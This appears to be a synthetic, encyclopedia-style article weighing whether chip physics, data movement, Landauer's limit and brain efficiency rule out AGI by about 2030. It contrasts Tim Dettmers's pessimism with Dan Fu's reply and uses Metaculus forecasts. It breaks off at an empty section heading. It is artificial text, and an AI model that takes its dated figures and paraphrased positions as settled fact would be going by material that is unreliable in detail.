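# Physical Limits and Near-Term Artificial General Intelligence, with the Comparisons to Vitalism and Early Flight

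## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of mental work humans can do. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build one, and some of the people in charge expect to succeed within a few years. Other researchers think AGI is a long way off or will never exist. Many of these sceptics argue from physics that computer chips are reaching limits of size and heat, and that the human brain works more efficiently than any chip can. Others doubt that a computer can reproduce a mind at all. Their opponents answer that the brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so general intelligence must be physically possible. They add that earlier sceptics were just as sure that chemists could not make the products of life and that heavy machines could not fly. "Near" in this debate usually means by about 2030, though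 some authors name other dates.

### What counts as AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. By some older definitions, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it came with the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. Those early models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to attempt almost anything. Agüera y Arcas takes "general" to mean that breadth, which a pocket calculator lacks despite being superhuman at one narrow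 job.

Most current definitions cover mental work only. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It leaves out motor skills because it is meant to measure mental ability, not physical ability. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests AI systems with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

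Other definitions also include physical work. *Physical AI* (2026) describes "physical AGI" as a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the world, and that can solve unfamiliar practical problems about as well as a capable human. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which, read literally, includes many physical tasks in jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Such definitions used to be more common. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the physical part was dropped from the usual definitions once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer. Sceptics can also broaden the definition as they argue. The Hinternet's *AGI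 Is Impossible* acknowledges that it began with "any intellectual task" and then argued as though the definition had been "any task".

A stricter standard concerns mistakes, and adopting it can reverse a forecast even when the view of the hardware stays the same. Tim Dettmers, who researches large language models and the hardware that runs them, wrote some years ago in forum comments, as tim_dettmers, that an AGI should answer as a competent human would and make no "silly" errors. He expected that AGI would probably never arrive under that definition. He said he would roughly agree with a colleague's far more optimistic forecast if the system could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average.

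In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the term "artificial general intelligence". They argue that humans are not general either. In their view, evolution fitted us to a narrow range of tasks, and we fail to notice the rest because we cannot do them. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these.

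How much the choice of definition matters is easiest to see on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. It runs two questions about the arrival of AGI, each with nearly two thousand forecasters. For the easier one, which began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, a single system must do four things, all of them on a screen:

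- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by conversation;
- score 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles;
- beat three quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- learn to explore an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the terms of the harder question, which include a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify the machine, a 90% average on exam questions from many fields, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

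In 2026 the forecasters' median date for the easier system was September 2027, with a range from late 2026 to late 2029. For the harder one it was November 2030, with a range extending to October 2036. If "near" means by 2030, these forecasts imply that AGI is probably near by one list of tests and that the odds are about even by the other. The robot requirement does not account for the whole gap, since the harder question also has a tougher Turing test. News moves these dates too, and in March 2026 the median for the harder system was September 2032. But the wording of the question shifted the median by about three years, more than several months of rapid progress did.

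### Four meanings of "AGI will not happen"

The sceptical position is also ambiguous. Someone who says that AGI will not happen may mean that it is physically impossible, or that it is possible but not on silicon chips, not at a price anyone could afford, or not soon. People often confuse these claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

The claim that artificial general intelligence is physically impossible is about the laws of nature, so charts of AI progress and chip prices have little to do with it. Physics and the philosophy of mind matter more, and the most important argument is the existence proof, the argument that general intelligence is physically possible because human brains have it. A sceptic who rejects this argument has to say what a brain has that no built thing could have. Some say that intelligence requires inner experience as well as performance.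 A machine could then pass every test and still only simulate intelligence, so Goldfeder and colleagues set this view aside because no experiment could decide it.

The existence proof has much less force against the claim that AGI cannot run on silicon, because brains are not made of silicon. The evidence for that claim comes from engineering: how small a transistor can get, how much heat a square centimetre of chip can shed, how far a signal travels in a billionth of a second, and how reliably a factory can stack circuits in three dimensions. In his forum comments, Dettmers ruled out only one kind of machine when he called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". He allowed that quantum computers, which exploit the physics of very small systems to calculate in a different way, might achieve it in the later 2030s.

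A thing can also be possible but too expensive. In the extreme case, a problem is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. Mathematical proofs bear on whether a problem is intractable, while the evidence about ordinary expense comes from budgets, electricity supplies and the speed at which costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. A claim that AGI is unaffordable therefore needs either a date or a reason to think the cost will stop falling.

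"Not soon" is the most modest of the four claims, and the hardest to test before the date has passed. Its supporters usually point to abilities that researchers do not yet know how to build. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. But knowing what is missing is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Hassabis has named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as things AI still lacks, yet by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Less than a year earlier he had said five to ten years. Evidence on how quickly gaps of this kind have closed in the past, and on whether the remaining ones are of the same kind, would help to settle the matter.

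### Why computing power matters

Three of these four claims depend at least partly on computing power. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for using them to calculate an output from an input. To set the parameters, a training program gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts all the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this across trillions of words. Running the model means calculating an answer to a user's question without changing the parameters. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for running the model every time somebody uses it.

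The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine does it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, and running takes about two per parameter for each fragment the model reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text. Training needs

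6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A chip that sustained 500 trillion FLOP/s would need about 380 years for this computation, and ten thousand such chips working perfectly in parallel would need two weeks. An answer 1,000 fragments long takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than half a second of arithmetic for one chip. Real machines do worse because they also spend time and energy moving numbers between memory and arithmetic units and from chip to chip.

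Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, but the phrase can make a gap sound smaller than it is. In *Will scaling work?*, an older essay written as a debate, the sceptic reminds his opponent that being five orders of magnitude short of training data means needing 100,000 times as much.

Better algorithms also help, since they let a developer reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Effective compute combines the two: it is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues build up its growth from three yearly factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together,

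1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Three more years of this would bring a thousandfold increase. The result is sensitive to each factor, though. If spending merely stayed level, the yearly growth would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and three years would bring a factor of about 90. If algorithms improved six times a year, as one estimate that they cite has it, the yearly figure would be above 20.

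The main evidence that more effective compute makes a system more intelligent is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. When developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it, its errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers have used the curve from small models to predict the results of larger ones well, at least over a limited range. More computation also lets a finished model work through a problem for longer before it answers, and lets a laboratory run more copies and more experiments. Genewein and colleagues caution that some scaling laws have broken down and that nobody knows how much ability a given increase in effective compute adds. If every tenfold increase adds one equal step of ability, a thousandfold increase adds three steps, but if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it multiplies ability by a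 thousand.

Some of the sceptics accept this link between computing power and intelligence as firmly as the optimists do. Dettmers wrote that intelligence is "all about compute capabilities", and his argument depends on that premise, because a shortage of computing power would hardly matter if ability came from something else. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues instead that making existing models bigger has almost no hope of producing AGI. On that view, progress depends on basic research, and the future of chips is nearly irrelevant.

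### Who stands where

The dispute over hardware is mainly between Dettmers and Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes the low-level programs chips run. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers bases his argument on what he calls "the physical reality of computation". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu replies that developers are leaving most of the power of existing chips unused. Other sceptics are less concerned with chips and think the obstacle lies in unsolved research problems or in the nature of minds. Hassabis and others expect AGI within a few years. His colleagues at Google DeepMind think it may come within a decade, but allow that it could take longer than a few years. Goldfeder and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, fit neither camp, since they think human-like generality is the wrong target but still want machines that surpass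 humans at anything important.

These arguments often refer to two episodes from the history of science, vitalism and early flight. Vitalism was the view that living things depend on a principle or force that non-living matter lacks. Textbooks often date its decline from 1828, when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler artificially made urea, a component of urine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, claim in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* that people who think a machine could never be truly intelligent are repeating the vitalists' mistake.

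The other episode is early flight. Aeroplanes first flew at around the time engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, although much about how birds fly was still a mystery. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that the size and training time of neural networks may play the role for AI that engine power played for flight, though he calls the precedent weak evidence.

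## The case that computer chips are running out of room

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers argues that people who forecast AGI treat computation as abstract, when every calculation happens in matter that takes up space, gives off heat and has to get its inputs from somewhere. A month later he disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text from remarks he had dictated. The argument is still his, and he edited the result, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase.

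### Moving numbers costs more than multiplying them

Dettmers describes useful computation as bringing distant pieces of information together in one place and combining them into something new. Smaller transistors have made the combining much more efficient, but they have improved the movement of information much less, because a large memory takes up room and signals have to cross it. He gives the example of caches, the stores of fast memory on a processor. The three levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. Most of a modern chip's area goes to memory. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic on a chip, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

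Measurements of energy use support his view. According to figures the computer scientist John Hennessy gives in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, one fetch from main memory, outside the processor chip, uses 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit arithmetic step uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading a single bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 16 × 5 = 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one arithmetic step.

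Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching numbers by using each number many times before discarding it. Most of an AI model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the answer, so each number is used in about 2n/3 operations. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetching when n is about 800, and more when n is larger.

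Dettmers thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is already close to the physical optimum because it does its two main jobs in about the simplest way possible. One kind of layer processes each word fragment separately, and another, called attention, gathers information from the rest of the text. If he is right, a better design is unlikely to make up for slowing hardware progress. But he gives no calculation to support this claim, and he allows that research on attention might still lead to some improvement.

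He also claims that the time and energy needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, which is too strong. The delay along a bare wire does grow that way, but engineers place amplifiers along long wires to prevent this, and the energy grows only in proportion to length. The problem he describes still exists at the lower rate.

### Gains that come only once

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many arithmetic steps at the same time. Dettmers claims that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Since then, in his view, manufacturers have added a series of features, each of which gives one jump and no more:

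- arithmetic on 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones;
- Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at a time;
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor;
- a unit that copies blocks of data while the arithmetic continues;
- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers.

Shorter numbers are the clearest example of why such gains run out. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. The count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore makes the circuit sixteen times smaller. But two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit, and models lose accuracy well before that. Dettmers, who used to research this subject, believes that 4 bits is the limit. Any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

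He connects this to a general rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Particle physicists have had to build ever more expensive machines to test more fundamental laws, and the newest results have mostly ruled theories out. Language models follow a similar pattern. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation, and a dollar buys 49% more computation every year, a developer with a fixed budget gets a step about every six years. If chips stop improving, three such steps raise the cost of a project from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

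Dettmers thinks chips have stopped improving in the way that matters, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Engineers can still make some gains by arranging chips better within a rack, the cabinet that holds them, and by moving stored intermediate results around it faster. He expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects improvements only in memory and chip packaging. He thinks even a superintelligent designer would not help much, because so little is left to design.

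His conclusion also depends on his counting physical work as part of AGI. He doubts that robots will ever learn most of that work, because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. So even if chips improved for another fifty years, AGI in his sense might not arrive. Someone who defines AGI as mental work alone can accept everything he says about robots and still expect AGI.

### What can now be checked

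The claim about 2018 is the easiest to test, and it is wrong about performance per dollar. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as those sold in early 2023, a growth rate of about 49% a year. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it uses, so a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic does not by itself count as progress.

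Dettmers could answer that these gains came from his one-off features, and some did. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes 16-bit units and Tensor Cores as functions that Nvidia added for AI, and the P100 had no Tensor Cores. But manufacturers have been finding one-off features for about a decade, and a long enough series of them is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. The disagreement is about whether manufacturers will find more, which a graph of past performance cannot show.

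Some people who do not share his conclusion support him on this point. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examined 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. It predicted that progress in GPUs of the present type would stop between 2027 and 2035, based on how small a transistor can be and still work. The chip industry's own roadmap, according to *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, also warns that transistors are nearing a minimum useful size. The same post repeats an old joke about the growing number of people who predict the end of Moore's law.

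In August or September 2020, Dettmers posted as tim_dettmers in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a page on the web forum LessWrong where people gave their odds for AGI. He called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". He wrote that nobody can build structures smaller than atoms and that a surface can shed only so much heat. Finer printing also brings more defects, light travels only so far in a second, and on-chip memory does not get faster in proportion to its size. He expected chips to meet all these limits "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic, and that mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only part of themselves for each input, might add another one or two.

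The timing was wrong, and so was his prediction that models "will not improve much further". GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test of ten mental abilities devised by Hendrycks et al. The forecast's estimate of the remaining room is harder to judge. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) cites growth of 4.2 times a year in the computation used for the largest training runs. At that rate, the runs grew about 450-fold between the forecast and that paper in November 2024. This is more than two orders of magnitude but less than the three or four the forecast allowed with mixtures of experts. But the forecast was about "capability" and may not have referred to training computation.

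Dettmers's concession about definitions matters more than either number. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* observed that his ban on "silly" mistakes gave him a substantially different forecast. Once such mistakes were allowed, he roughly agreed with Ethan Perez, another AI researcher. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would be enough and would produce AGI between 2024 and 2037, most likely around 2029. He spread another 60% evenly over the years to 2100 and left 15% for later dates or never. None of this required a quantum computer, so even in 2020 Dettmers did not believe that physics ruled out a machine that beats people on average.

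Other members of the forum disputed the physics as well. One member, replying in the *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, agreed that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, was the main difficulty, but attributed it to the memory technologies then in use. The reply suggested denser memory, chips assembled from smaller pieces, and optical links as solutions. The same member argued that the speed of light was not an obstacle, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer nearly the size of the moon could match the brain's delays. In *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a discussion of Dettmers's views from 2021, a reader added that physical limits restrict what a chip can do but not how cheaply a factory can make it.

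The first of the "maybe two" years from the 2025 essay has passed. AI models kept improving quickly during it, so progress has not plateaued yet. The second year ends in December 2027. Dettmers also allowed for progress from better software.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied within about a week. According to Together AI's summary, he accepts that hardware has limits but denies that AI systems are anywhere near them. His argument has several steps, which imply different amounts of headroom.

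He begins with utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program uses. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often achieved only about 20%. If better programs doubled that to 40%, the same chips would do twice as much useful work. Reaching 100%, which no real program will do, would increase it five-fold.

When a finished model answers questions, utilisation is often below 10%. Much of the waste comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes, so the opportunity for improvement may be smaller than that figure suggests. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second from its memory. To stay busy, it has to do nearly 600 FLOP for each number it reads. Producing one word fragment for one user takes only two FLOP per parameter, so the chip would run at about a third of one per cent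 of its peak speed. It needs roughly 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. Dettmers likewise writes that large models run efficiently only for companies with many users. He also thinks better software could bring that efficiency to smaller operators, which comes close to granting Fu's argument.

Fu's next source of improvement is FP4, arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second and halves the data it has to move. At the end of 2025, developers had barely started to train models this way, but they have since adopted 4-bit numbers for running models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that the released version of DeepSeek's V4 model stores some of its parameters in 4 bits and the rest in 8. That supports Fu's claim that the gain was available, but it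 also means developers are now using up the last item on Dettmers's list.

Finally, Fu calls models a lagging indicator. The models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and the capabilities of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet been demonstrated. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives an example. Nvidia's older eight-chip systems hold at most 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, while its newer 72-chip racks hold 14 to 20 terabytes. Until OpenAI had enough of the new racks, which Nesov expected in mid to late 2026, it would probably have to keep a smaller model as its main product.

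Doubling utilisation and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would give roughly a fourfold gain (2 × 2). With perfect utilisation the gain would be tenfold (5 × 2), which is the "next order of magnitude" that Together AI mentions. If a developer also trained on 100,000 chips instead of 20,000, and each chip was 2.5 times as fast, that would multiply the gain by another 12.5 (5 × 2.5), for a total of 50 in the modest case and 125 in the perfect one. This last factor, however, comes from buying more and faster chips rather than from recovering wasted capacity.

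The largest training runs have been growing 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate they would use up the fiftyfold increase in computation in under three years. The tenfold gain from software and number formats would last about 19 months. Fu has a good answer to the claim that scaling must stop almost at once, but his factors are also one-off gains, since nobody can double utilisation from 60%. The two men's positions therefore differ by fewer years than the titles of their essays suggest.

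Dettmers and Fu also agree about a good deal. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), they agreed that AI matters through its usefulness and its spread through the economy. Fu said that AI agents could already help write the low-level programs that GPUs run, which is his speciality and among the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers thinks that people who do not learn to use agents will fall behind. When Fu says that AGI can happen, he seems to mean something like generally useful AI, and Dettmers also thinks much of that already exists.

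### Landauer's limit

Neither man's essay settles how far chips could improve in principle. Physics gives a lower bound on the energy that ordinary computing needs, and the physicist Rolf Landauer worked it out in 1961. A bit of memory can be in one of two states. Erasing it means forcing it into a fixed state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. That reduces the entropy of the memory, roughly its disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T the least heat is

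E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, which is a warm room,

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule therefore pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for this quantity, which is kT without the ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that the slip makes no difference.)

Converting this into FLOP takes an assumption about how many bits each step erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, reason that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. They allow a little more for intermediate results and round up to 10. The limit is then

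3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Today's chips manage about 10¹³, so this leaves room for a factor of about three million, or six and a half orders of magnitude.

No chip of the present kind will get near the figure from Landauer's limit. If the energy barrier between a bit's two states were only kT ln 2, heat would flip the bit constantly. The chance of a flip at each attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E = kT ln 2. Raising the barrier to 40kT cuts the chance to about 4 in 10¹⁸ but takes 58 times the energy. A real multiplier also switches many more transistors than the bits it loses. Ho and colleagues assume 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each switch. The middle of the resulting range is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule, less than a thousandth of the figure from Landauer's limit.

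They then add the energy used by the wires and lost to leakage, the current that seeps through transistors even when they are idle. That lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit arithmetic, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. They aim to be right to within an order of magnitude, so the true factor could be as low as 20 or as high as 2,000. The estimate applies to CMOS, the standard way of building chips from transistors, and assumes a chip designed for efficiency at the expense of almost everything else.

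A 200-fold gain is 2.3 orders of magnitude, very close to the two orders that Dettmers allowed in 2020. Measured by efficiency, he and Epoch AI's researchers nearly agree on how much room today's chip technology has left, but they differ on how soon it will run out. According to the figures Ho and colleagues cite, computing per joule has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 21 years. The physics of heat gives no reason for improvement to end in 2027, though engineering problems or lack of money might end it then.

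### Whether wiring is the real limit

Engineers often object that Landauer's limit is about logic, while most of the energy in a real chip goes into moving bits. The objection is right about Landauer's limit. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, which costs ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (its ability to hold charge) and V is the voltage. Wires on chips have about 2 picofarads of capacitance per centimetre, and that figure has hardly changed in one or two decades. At 0.65 volts, sending one bit one centimetre costs

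½ × 2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.65² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

or about 150 million times the cost of erasing it at Landauer's limit. Anyone who forecasts progress from the six and a half orders of magnitude has to explain what happens to the wires.

The objection does not apply to the 200-fold estimate, because Ho and colleagues included the wires' energy use. Comparing their figure for switching alone with their combined figure suggests that wires and leakage would use about three quarters of the energy in the best possible chip.

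Building such a chip would be very hard, though. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, each operation can use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. At 0.65 volts, that is enough to move one bit five micrometres, about a tenth of the width of a hair. Designers would have to lower the voltage a long way and keep nearly every number right beside the circuit that uses it. Better insulation around the wires could cut their capacitance by a factor of about four at most. Spacing the wires further apart would also help, but it would make the chip bigger, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100's clock. Dettmers is right that moving data is the hard part, and on this evidence it would stop chip designers well before Landauer's limit did.

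### Training runs spread over many chips

The distance between chips is a problem too. Developers want a training run to finish within a few months, so a bigger run needs more chips working at once, and the chips have to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month run could get before this exchange held it back.

Splitting a matrix multiplication across more chips increases the data movement needed for each FLOP. Each chip's share of the work is like a block, with the arithmetic as its volume and the data the chip has to move as its surface area. With eight times as many chips, each block has edges half as long. The arithmetic per chip falls to an eighth, but the data per chip falls only to a quarter, so each FLOP requires twice as much data movement. Beyond some number of chips, they spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

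Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with 2024 technology, utilisation begins to fall when training runs reach about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the limit of efficient training at 2 × 10²⁸. This is about a hundred times the largest run before November 2024, and at the usual growth rate developers would reach it around the end of 2027. Faster links between chips, of a kind already on sale, would raise the limit to about 10³⁰. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, training reaches what they call a latency wall at about 10³¹, beyond which adding chips cannot make a larger run possible.

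That wall exists because some steps have to happen in order. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, so the next batch has to wait. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the results of the layer before. Take a network of 200 layers, and suppose that signals need 10 microseconds to get through each layer, once forwards and once backwards. A batch then takes at least

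200 × 2 × 10 microseconds = 4 milliseconds,

and three months has room for just under two billion batches. To learn from more data in that time, the developer has to make the batches bigger.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph propose remedies that include bigger batches and networks with fewer but wider layers. Either could allow much larger runs, but they warn that both may be hard to achieve, since past a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. They expect better hardware connections to add no more than two orders of magnitude. They also say their model is somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out some of the data that real training has to move.

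This is the hardware evidence most favourable to Dettmers. It is based on the same mechanism and places the problem in about the same year, but the problem is milder. At 10²⁸ FLOP a training run becomes less efficient, whereas he expects further improvement to become "physically infeasible". A developer who could wait six months, or who had better links, could go further. The limit also applies only to single training runs. A company that runs a finished model for millions of people can use as many separate copies as it can pay for, because the copies do not need to exchange data.

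### The room left in total

Better chips are only one way to get more effective compute. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimated how far each source of growth could go if physical limits were the only constraint.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| Better chips of any kind, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 |
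| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the energy the sun emits | about 9 more |

Software and better chips of any kind together account for 19 orders of magnitude. Making more chips on Earth brings the total to 24, and capturing all the sun's energy would bring it to 33. The 2 orders of magnitude for present chips come from the same 200-fold estimate by Epoch AI, so they do not independently confirm it. The figure for making more chips is based on electricity supply. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might multiply the total supply by 3,000.

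Software accounts for 13 of the 19 orders of magnitude, and this is the weakest estimate in the table. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. They add another 4 to 12 orders for better data and better methods than the brain's, and the middle of that range brings the total to 13. GPT-6 has since arrived. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the largest training runs of autumn 2026 would have used a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, so the starting gap was probably closer to three orders than five. That would reduce the software total to about 11 orders, which is still a factor of about 100 billion. None of these totals includes a date, so a sceptic of near-term AGI can accept all of them.

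Even Landauer's limit might not be final, since it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards. An ordinary adder takes in 3 and 5, puts out 8, and discards the inputs. A reversible one would put out 8 and 3, from which the 5 can be recovered, so it would erase nothing. Such a machine could also save most of the energy that goes into charging wires, by raising and lowering the voltage gradually and recovering the charge. If each change takes 100 times as long as the wire's natural response time, the loss is about a fiftieth of the usual ½CV². But the machine would be much slower, so it would take many more chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible designs because they would require redesigning the whole chip. So far these designs exist only as small laboratory circuits, and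 they won't help anyone reach AGI by 2030.

A limit on chips rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than the limit allows. In 2020 tim_dettmers was sure that AGI needed more, and wrote that computers would fall "very, very far short of human processing capabilities". His conclusion depends on his estimate of how much computing a brain does, which was far higher than most.

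## The case that the brain is too efficient to match

Dettmers's high estimate of the brain's computing power, from 2015, is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Whatever the true figure, the brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single current AI chip uses 1,000 watts or more. If chips need far more energy than brains to do the same thinking, AGI could be possible in principle and still need more electricity than anyone can generate. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gives estimates of the power required, and even the lower one is hundreds of times the generating capacity of the United States.

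### Why equal intelligence might need equal computation

Their paper is about superintelligence, meaning a system significantly smarter than people, but they think the energy problem is an obstacle to any AGI built from present-day chips. They don't think an artificial mind is impossible in principle. They assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations as complex as the brain's at the same rate. They compare a car with an ox, which operate differently but must do the same amount of work to pull a cart a given distance. They don't think clever programming can avoid this requirement, because they consider clever programs too brittle to count as intelligent.

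Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's computation so high because of what happens inside each neuron. An artificial neuron in an AI model multiplies each input by a number, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. In a living neuron, proteins change shape, genes switch on and off, and chemical signals spread through the cell, all of which can affect when the neuron fires. They say that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice".

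### The Erasi equation

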